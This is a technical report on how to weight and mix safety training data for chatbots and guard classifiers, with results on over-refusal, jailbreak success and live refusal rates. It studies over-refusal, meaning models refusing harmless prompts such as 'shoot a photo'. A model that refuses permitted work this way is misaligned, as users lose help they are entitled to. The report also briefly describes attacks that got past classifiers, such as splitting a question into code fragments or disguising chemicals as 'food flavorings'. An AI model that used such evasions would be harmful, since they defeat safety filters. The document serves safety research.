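A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 5.5. As training continues, the margins keep growing and this fixed difference matters less. If the loss instead falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin gets. On two image datasets, the new loss with weights improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Stopping training early also helped with either loss.

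These experiments used classifiers, but weights should keep some of their effect when fine-tuning a chatbot, because fine-tuning is usually short. BERT normally gets three or four passes through the data, whereas the effect of the more extreme weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiment took over 100 passes to wear off. Most prompts also have many acceptable replies, so the model can't predict the training replies perfectly without memorising them. Weights are more likely to lose their effect when a guard model is trained until it makes no mistakes on its training set, or when a small set of safety examples is repeated many times.

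Weights may have little effect even in short runs. In *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024), multiplying the loss on rare types of satellite image by factors between 1.5 and 10 had no consistent effect on accuracy. A developer should therefore train once with the weights and once without, and check whether the behaviour differs.

Setting the weights before training and keeping them constant also helps, because it gives the model a more stable target. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that weight each word fragment using a language model's own output probabilities. It shows that Dynamic Fine-Tuning, whose weights change as the model learns, trains the model towards a distribution heavily concentrated on its most likely outputs.

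In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer chooses the prompts, so the simplest approach is to sample them in the desired proportions. An and colleagues found that resampling also beat weighting in a reinforcement-learning task that involved predicting one strategy's results from data collected under another. But the right proportions may still have little effect. Some common methods compare each reply's score with the average for the same prompt. If the model already refuses an attack every time and all the refusals score the same, every difference is zero and stays zero however heavily the prompt is weighted.

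### Experiments with generated text

The closest precedents weight generated text to improve a model that will face real text, though none of them matches safety prompts to user traffic. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, had GPT-3.5 write training examples for three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, spotting irony in tweets and recognising paraphrases. They also had 200 to 400 real examples for each task. One small classifier learned from the real examples and another from the generated ones. The weight of a generated text x with label y, in a method they call IMP-Loss, is

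w = (probability of y given x, according to the real-data classifier)/(probability of y given x, according to the generated-data classifier).

An example gets a high weight if the classifier trained on real data assigns its label a high probability and the other classifier assigns it a low one. A variant, DIMP-Loss, replaces the denominator with the current prediction of the model being trained, which avoids training a separate classifier. The table shows accuracy on real test data.

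| Training data and method | Financial news | Irony | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set, no weights | 78.1% | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| Generated set, no weights | 77.4% | 76.9% | 72.0% |
| Generated set, IMP-Loss | 82.1% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| Generated set, DIMP-Loss | 82.7% | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| Large real set, no weights | 84.7% | 68.8% | 80.9% |

Without weights, thousands of generated examples did slightly worse than a few hundred real ones on two of the tasks. With weights, they did better on all three. However, IMP-Loss corrects a different mismatch from the one between generated prompts and traffic. The full density ratio for labelled data has two parts:

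p(x, y)/q(x, y) = [p(x)/q(x)] × [p(y|x)/q(y|x)].

IMP-Loss estimates only the second part, which reduces the influence of doubtful labels. Kuo and colleagues assume that the first part is about 1, meaning that careful prompting has already made the generated texts resemble real ones, but this is the most questionable assumption for safety data.

*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of phone keyboards, comes closer to matching users. The researchers wanted to train a model to fix typing mistakes without collecting what people typed, so they had a large language model add grammatical errors to about 1.2 million clean sentences and then added simulated typing errors.

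To judge which sentences resembled real typing, they used two language models with only about 8 million parameters each. One had learned from public web text. The other started as a copy of it and then learned from users' typing on their phones, under differential privacy with ε below 10. Let S_public and S_private be the average log-probabilities that the two models give to the words of a sentence. The weight is

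w = 0.01 + 1.99 × σ(40.64 × S_private − 30.44 × S_public − 1.59),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A sentence therefore gets a high weight if the private model finds it likely relative to the public one.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the three numbers using live tests of ten earlier models on real users. They chose the values so that the models' weighted scores on stored test data best predicted live results, such as how often people accepted a correction. The weights reduced the squared prediction error on those ten models by 21%. On five other models the error also fell, but it varied too much between measures for this to be strong evidence.

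In training, the researchers used the weights only to filter the generated sentences, keeping those with a weight of at least 1, which were about half. The final model scored 2.47% to 7.18% better on key live measures than the model trained on Google's older data. But it also had far more training data and an extra training stage, and no live test measured the effect of the filter alone. On stored test data, filtering raised the weighted share of good corrections from 71.5% to 73.3% on the older set and from 88.9% to 89.5% on the generated one.

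Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did separate weighting from filtering in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*. They start from the finding that fine-tuning a chatbot on a customer's data can undo its safety training. They used 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and learned weights that moved the dataset towards 50 trusted examples and away from 5,000 harmful ones. They then kept the 4,000 examples with the highest weights and also used the weights in the loss. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

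| Method | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 |
| Weights only | 0.377 |
| Random removal of a fifth of the data | 0.360 |
| DSIR | 0.235 |
| Removal of the fifth with the lowest weights | 0.205 |
| Removal and weights together | 0.197 |

Almost all of the benefit came from removing suspicious examples. Weighting alone did no better than discarding examples at random, so its small benefit may be noise. The learned weights were mild, mostly between about 0.6 and 1.6, so harmful examples kept much of their influence. DSIR was also effective, but it cut accuracy on a news-classification task from 87.6% to 75.7%, while the researchers' own method kept it at 85.9%.

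Weights can also correct the replies in a training set. Preference training gives a model several replies to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the better ones. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address the case where some of those replies come from other models and differ from what people prefer. Their method, DoRA, trains classifiers to recognise human-preferred replies and turns the classifiers' odds into weights, as in density-ratio estimation. It combines these with a loss that emphasises the examples the model handles worst:

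λ × log(average of exp(w × ℓ/λ)),

where a smaller λ puts more emphasis on those examples.

Adding DoRA to three training methods improved most of their win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o. With Mistral-7B on a dialogue dataset, the win rates rose from 75.0% to 78.0%, from 76.5% to 79.8% and from 72.8% to 84.0%. For the third method, the weights alone raised the win rate to 80.8%, while the emphasis on hard examples alone lowered it to 65.0%. With a Llama model on the same dataset, the gains were smaller, at 0.7 to 2.5 points. On a summarisation dataset, five of the six results across the two models improved, by 1.3 to 4.5 points, and one got slightly worse.

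*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that standard preference training does worse when preferences differ between training and evaluation, and that its two robust versions hold up better. These versions do not change the mix of prompts, so they would not correct a dataset with too many questions about nerve agents.

### Correcting a classifier's scores

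A guard model that outputs a probability of harm can often be corrected without retraining. Suppose harmful prompts are a share π_train of its training data and a share π of traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt is harmful are

odds = [p(x|harmful)/p(x|harmless)] × [share harmful/share harmless].

If only label shift is present, the first factor is the same in training and deployment. Dividing out the old shares and multiplying by the new ones gives the prior correction:

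new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)]/[π_train/(1 − π_train)].

For example, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training data was harmful, the harmful and harmless shares are equal and cancel out of the correction. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the corrected odds are then 99 × 1/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of 9%. The table gives the corrected probabilities for other scores from the same balanced training set.

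| Original score | 0.1% of traffic harmful | 1% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 8% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 99% | 99.8% |

The correction never changes which of two prompts is rated more dangerous, so in practice it moves the threshold for blocking. It also needs accurate scores, and neural networks are often overconfident. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same in training, but in traffic they correspond to a 9% and a 50% chance of harm. An error in the assumed prevalence matters just as much.

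The main condition for using weights is that harmful and harmless prompts in training each resemble their counterparts in traffic. HaloGuard's training data don't meet this condition, because most of the harmless prompts are close to a policy boundary, while nearly all harmless prompts in traffic are plain. A guard model with three outputs could correct for this by multiplying each class's probability by its share of traffic, dividing by its share of the training data, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

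Suppose such a model rates a prompt as 60% likely to be harmful, 39.9% borderline and 0.1% plain, and that traffic is 0.5% harmful, 1.5% borderline and 98% plain. Correcting all three shares gives a 32% chance of harm. Combining the two harmless classes gives only 1.4%, because it treats borderline prompts as if they were as common as plain ones. Even the three-class correction assumes that generated attacks resemble real ones. If they don't, changing the class shares can't fix the problem.

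### Should training match traffic?

The case for weighting training data to match real traffic is that training then minimises the average loss on that traffic. This matters most for ambiguous prompts. If most training questions about poisons come from would-be murderers, the model will learn to refuse crime writers and worried parents too. A classifier trained on traffic proportions also gives probabilities that need no correction for base rates.

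When training data is weighted to match real traffic, rare harms almost disappear from it. If disguised attacks are 0.05% of traffic and each training step uses 128 examples, about 94% of steps would include none. The average loss also counts every failure equally, so the model could score very well while failing on every disguised attack.

Weighting may be unnecessary if the model can learn the right answer everywhere. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues cite a result by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira that unweighted estimation is best for large samples when the model can represent the true relationship. In that case, coverage matters more than proportions. Real models have limits, and some prompts are ambiguous, so proportions still matter to some extent.

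Developers who want a low total cost of failures, and not just few failures, should multiply frequency by cost:

expected cost = sum over groups of P_g × C_g × (failure rate in group g),

where P_g is the group's share of traffic and C_g the cost of one failure. The target weight for each group is therefore proportional to P_g × C_g. The table applies this to the earlier example with four groups, taking the cost of an over-refusal as 1.

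| Cost of one harmful compliance | Ordinary | Borderline but harmless | Plainly harmful | Adversarial harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (traffic shares) | 98% | 1.5% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 94% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 1.0% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.3% | 75% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.03% | 88% | 10% |

Harmful prompts reach half the total weight when one harmful compliance is as bad as about 200 over-refusals. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, because it depends on what the user does with the answer, how easily they could have found it elsewhere, and what an innocent person loses when the model refuses. The ratio also varies within a group. If most adversarial prompts were disguised requests for help with weapons, and each success was as bad as 100,000 over-refusals while complying with a plain harmful request was still as bad as 1,000, adversarial prompts would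 get 90% of the weight instead of 8%.

Training a guard model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can already give misses extra weight, because harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic. To minimise expected loss, the model should block a prompt when the probability that it is harmful times the loss from a miss exceeds the probability that it is harmless times the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should block any prompt whose probability of harm, after the prior correction, is above about 0.1%. When 0.1% of traffic is harmful, that threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.5 from a model trained on balanced data. A developer who uses such a model and blocks everything above 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

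Cost weights measure how much each mistake matters, not how many examples a model needs. At a cost of 1,000, a set of 10,000 examples would include only 25 borderline prompts and more than 8,000 harmful ones. A model trained on that set would probably refuse anything that sounded dangerous. The developer could instead include 2,500 borderline prompts and give each a weight of 0.01. A large network could still learn from them in a long training run, for the same reason that the effect of weights fades, but they might have almost no effect in a short one.

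Some developers choose the proportions of training data by measuring their effect on performance. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adjusted the shares of a large fine-tuning collection, Tulu 3, for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its method raised the share of safety examples from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut mathematics from 57.77% to 12.81%. The result depends on which tests the developer includes and how much each one counts, so the developer must still judge how serious each kind of failure is.

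### Training for the worst group

A developer who can't agree on costs or doesn't trust the traffic shares could try to make the model's worst group as good as possible. Worst-group training minimises

the largest of R_1, R_2, ..., R_K,

where R_k is the average loss in group k. A common method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), starts with a weight g_k for each group and repeatedly updates it:

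new g_k is proportional to old g_k × exp(ν × R_k),

where ν controls the speed. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. As an illustration, suppose the four groups start with equal weights, ν is 10, and the losses equal the earlier failure rates of 0.1%, 8%, 2% and 20%. After one update, ordinary prompts have 9% of the weight, borderline ones 19%, plainly harmful ones 10% and adversarial ones 62%.

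The method needs no estimate of traffic, but it implicitly treats a 20% rate of over-refusal as just as bad as a 20% rate of harmful compliance. The choice of groups also matters, because a serious weakness within a large group can go unnoticed. If one group contains many wrong labels or ambiguous prompts, its loss stays high and it receives most of the weight. Zhu and colleagues call the result over-pessimism, in which a few bad examples dominate training and overall performance suffers. Dividing each group's loss by an acceptable level for that group would reduce the problem, but someone has to choose those levels.

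The effect of worst-group training can also fade, as it can with ordinary weighting. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, very wide networks trained with a squared-error loss end up close to the unweighted result even if the weights change during training. In their demonstration, a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one) converged to the same parameters under unweighted training, fixed weights and Group DRO. Penalising large parameters helped only if the penalty was strong enough to noticeably worsen performance on the training data. A developer who wants better results on a rare group may therefore have to accept a worse fit elsewhere, or generate more varied examples of that group.

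## What a badly chosen mixture costs

Several research groups have changed the safety examples in a training mixture, retrained the model and counted its mistakes. Training on too many refusals makes a model refuse harmless questions, and leaving out disguised attacks leaves it vulnerable to them. Most of these experiments used small models and deliberately difficult test prompts, so their error rates don't apply directly to ordinary traffic.

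### Adding refusals

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the mixture. Each safety example paired a request written to provoke a harmful answer with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

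Without safety examples in the training mixture, 44 of 50 hand-checked replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the replies much less harmful and hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the mixture, the smaller LLaMA model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to "shoot a photo".

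The form of the requests also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. A developer who generates only questions could therefore end up with a model that is more likely to comply when users phrase harmful requests as instructions.

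### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 generated prompts with answers, and uses it to compare different kinds of safety data. Some prompts are direct harmful requests, and others are harmless questions that sound similar. The rest are disguised versions of both, which a language model wrote using tricks the researchers found in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus various parts of WildJailbreak.

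| Examples added | Direct attacks that succeed | Disguised attacks that succeed | Human-written jailbreaks that succeed | Direct harmless prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
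| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that were worded like jailbreaks. It also blocked nearly every disguised attack in WildJailbreak's test, but human-written jailbreaks from other sources succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the full mixture. The model had probably learned to react to the style of the generated jailbreaks. With harmless prompts in the same style, it could no longer rely on style to identify attacks, which would explain why adding them improved its defence against other attacks.

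A developer who tested only direct harmless prompts would have missed the problem. Removing all the harmless examples raised the refusal rate on those prompts from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of about three prompts out of 250.

The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to raise its average success rate at blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts above 95%. That is far more than the 500 to 1,000 examples in the earlier study, probably because the newer tests included disguised attacks.

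### Experiments on newer models

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the cleanest recent test of the mixture. It kept the attacks and their order the same and added one harmless prompt worded like an attack for each real one. The ranges in the table cover different test sets and different ways of choosing the attacks.

| Model size and test | Attacks only | Attacks and harmless prompts |
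|---|---|---|
| 8 billion: jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| 8 billion: plain harmless prompts refused | 32–36% | 14–17% |
| 8 billion: attacks that succeed | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% |
| 3 billion: jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| 3 billion: plain harmless prompts refused | 44–55% | 14–19% |
| 3 billion: attacks that succeed | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% |

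Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of prompt is in real traffic. Suppose that, as in the invented example with four groups, 1.5% of prompts are borderline but harmless and 0.05% are disguised attacks. If the larger model refused 18 percentage points fewer of the borderline prompts and complied with 3 points more of the attacks, then over a million prompts it would give 2,700 fewer needless refusals and 15 more harmful answers. The developer would have to decide whether one harmful answer is worse than 180 needless refusals.

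A fixed number of general examples can become too few as the refusal data grows. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes expanding the refusal data for a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model to 1,539 examples without adding any general data. The general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The paper then tests several general shares and recommends 40%, at which the model handled 93.8% of harmful prompts safely and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. Those percentages match 15 of 16 harmful prompts and 3 of 34 harmless ones, so the test is too small to show whether 40% is better than the neighbouring shares of 30% and 50%.

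Different kinds of harmless examples can have different effects. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that adding harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers, compared with training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone. Adding general examples as well reduced over-refusal further but led to more unsafe answers than adding only the dangerous-looking prompts. A developer therefore can't choose the best share of each ingredient separately and assume the combination will work.

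More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics training for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attacks generally succeeded less often as over-refusal rose. With one public safety dataset, Aegis, a small amount greatly reduced successful attacks, but larger amounts sometimes increased them again. *DataRx* suggests that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to them.

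Leaving safety data out can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when every new example is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models three times each on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Refusal also weakened in 18 runs on Dolly, another set of general instructions, and in 15 runs on a set of coding instructions. Training on narrower tasks usually changed harmful compliance by only a few points, though grade-school mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

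### How tests measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) is the classic test of over-refusal. Its 250 harmless prompts, on topics such as killing time or killing weeds, contain words or ideas that also occur in dangerous requests. The paper attributes many false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to certain words regardless of what the user means.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test. A language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on which ones were safe, leaving 80,000 prompts. The researchers then selected about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. They had found that randomly sampled natural prompts yielded "very few refusal cases".

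Selecting prompts this way is useful for comparing models, but the resulting over-refusal rate doesn't estimate the rate in deployment. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 prompts. If 1% of a product's traffic resembled these prompts and the model refused nothing else, its over-refusal rate would be 0.73%. If the share were 0.01%, the rate would be 0.0073%.

Choosing prompts that several models refuse may also concentrate wrong labels in the hard set. Cui and colleagues estimate that, if 10% of prompts were harmful before moderation, about 1.8% would still be harmful afterwards. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,400 prompts. A model should refuse these, but the test would count each refusal as a mistake, so a perfect score on the hard set may not be desirable.

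Older over-refusal tests now reveal little about leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they are close to saturated on the six models it examined. Newer formats are still difficult. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background reduced the average refusal rate for every model, which suggests that some refusals came from misunderstanding the audio context.

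The detector can change the result as well. A safety classifier usually labels a refusal as safe, even when the question was harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than a search for phrases such as "I cannot". The two kinds of measurement can also move in opposite directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model became less harmful between its first and fifth pass through Alpaca, while its compliance with unsafe requests generally rose. Both could happen if the model gave safe answers instead of refusing.

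### Refusals in live traffic

Anthropic has published some of the few refusal rates from real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic prompts and answers, which a model generates from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, or about 19 more refusals.

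Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The final one ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records what a filter would do without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all queries that were flagged. Wrong refusals therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, since some flagged queries may have been harmful. The figure also covers only the filter, and Claude itself may refuse other requests.

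The new design doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a system with the old design, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Different users and models may account for some of the change, but much of it probably came from the threshold.

WildChat was an imperfect substitute for production traffic. A system with a redesigned classifier had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat as the older system, but refused only 0.038% of production queries. A developer who tuned both systems on WildChat would expect them to interrupt the same number of users, but the older one interrupted nearly twice as many. The two systems protected different Claude models, so differences between their users may explain part of the gap.

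According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. This per-session rate isn't directly comparable with a per-query rate. If a filter flagged 0.05% of queries independently and each session had 20 queries, it would affect about 1% of sessions. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, and pass flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them.

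An average can also hide how unevenly a safeguard affects users. Fable 5 has a separate safeguard that deliberately weakens its help with developing competing models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected queries, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic.

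### False alarms when harm is rare

A filter that looks excellent on a balanced test can be wrong most of the time in deployment. If a share π of prompts is harmful, then

share of flags that are right = π × sensitivity/[π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate].

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags. The table shows what happens to a million prompts when a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

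| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.095% for half of its flags to be right. Even if the filter made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless test prompts, its false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and then only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

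The false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the developer tests. The original Constitutional Classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder science exam. A chatbot used in a hospital laboratory could therefore produce far more false alarms than a general one. Prior correction can't fix this because it adjusts only for a change in the share of harmful prompts.

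The same problem appears with real error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own replies. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were potentially harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. The flags help to identify conversations for review, so a false alarm does much less harm than a refusal would.

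Two-stage filters reduce the problem by using a classifier that needs little compute to select traffic for a more accurate one. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the first classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged less than 1% of that 5.5%. If one query in 1,000 is harmful and the first classifier catches 95% of them, about 1.7% of the queries that reach the second classifier are harmful, 17 times the share in all traffic. A developer weighting training or test data for the second classifier should match the queries it receives instead of the product's overall traffic.

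### Harmful prompts that safeguards miss

Generated or curated data can also leave a filter or model too permissive. The clearest example from user traffic is ToxicChat, where OpenAI Moderation caught only 11.7% of the messages that people labelled toxic. In the WildJailbreak experiment, 14.0% of human-written jailbreaks worked even on the model trained on the full mixture, compared with 1.7% of the disguised attacks in WildJailbreak's own test. Those jailbreaks were a fixed collection of templates, so 14.0% isn't the failure rate for current attackers, but the gap shows how much a test made the same way as the training data can overstate a model's safety.

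Part of the reason may be that public safety datasets contain simple attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* counted 5.5 to 6.9 tricks per prompt in attacks from public chat logs, but only 1.8 to 2.1 in three public safety training sets, including the one from Bianchi and colleagues. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers kept only logged prompts that fooled a lightly trained model. They also started from conversations in which OpenAI Moderation flagged the prompt or the reply, so WildJailbreak may lack some of the tricks that this detector misses.

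Professional testers found other gaps in Anthropic's classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful question among harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. This rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would succeed, because the testers were paid to find ways through.

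Deployment also provides some evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June 2026 that Anthropic's other methods had missed, though they don't attribute the misses to synthetic training data.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic could improve their classifiers. They also suggest generating examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Most production traffic is nowhere near that boundary, so adding these examples would make the mixture less representative.

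### Separating the mixture from other causes

The training mixture clearly causes some of these errors. Refusals of plain harmless prompts fell by more than half when the only change was adding harmless prompts to the same attacks. That addition also doubled the number of training examples, so longer training could explain some of the drop.

The quality of the answers also matters, and reweighting prompts does not correct bad answers. In the WildJailbreak study, adding existing public safety datasets raised the success rate of direct attacks from 59.1% to 66.0%. The researchers suspect that many of the answers labelled as preferred were only better than a bad alternative, and so were poor examples to imitate. In *Safety for Whom?*, replacing borrowed answers to harmless prompts with checked answers from the model itself reduced over-refusal, with a modest increase in unsafe answers.

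Sometimes a high rate of false alarms is intentional, as when Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions from Fable 5 at launch. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the later 85% drop came after Anthropic rewrote the rules separating allowed from restricted content. In Anthropic's published method, those rules also guide how training data is generated, so a policy change can change the mixture too. Without testing the two changes separately, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop.

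The classifier's ability limits what better data can achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally made fewer false alarms on chemistry questions while blocking attacks equally well, and concluded that the high false-alarm rate on difficult questions mostly reflects limited capability. Size mattered less in the WildJailbreak experiment. When trained on all four kinds of data, a model with 13 billion parameters let through 10.7% of human-written jailbreaks, compared with 14.0% for the smaller model, but refused almost as many direct harmless prompts (8.4% compared with 8.8%).

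A classifier's performance can also depend on what it reads. Cunningham and colleagues let the classifier that had screened prompts read the replies too, without retraining it. Testers then found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so the improvement could be chance, but any real gain came without changing the training mixture.

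Models that refuse more harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones too. Across the 32 models in OR-Bench, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). But these models differ in their data, policies, size and training methods, so we can't infer from the correlation how much over-refusal a given amount of safety data causes. Training Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording reduced both its refusals of harmless prompts and its compliance with harmful ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

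Random variation between training runs can also look like an effect of the mixture. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which changed details such as the order of the examples. Harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A developer who trains only one model on each of two mixtures could easily mistake a difference of that size for evidence that one mixture is better.

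## Checking corrected estimates against live traffic

A weighted failure rate predicts how often a model will fail with real users, and a developer can check it after release by grading the model's replies to them. Nobody appears to have published such a check for weighted safety prompts. The closest evidence comes from Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026 that replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. Its prompts come from real traffic and need no weights, so its errors roughly indicate the best accuracy that a weighted set of generated prompts could achieve.

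### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model with fixed instructions label every answer for each tracked behaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
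5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The forecast combines the old model's traffic with the new model's failure rates, so it is accurate only if users have similar conversations with both models. It also covers only a single answer, so it misses how the user would have replied. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

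The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier GPT-5 models. The researchers excluded conversations from opted-out users, temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so the "real" rates cover only the remaining traffic.

The GPT-5.4 check covered 20 behaviours, of which 11 involved disallowed content and nine involved dishonesty or other misaligned conduct. The table shows the rates of ten of these behaviours per 100,000 answers.

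| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
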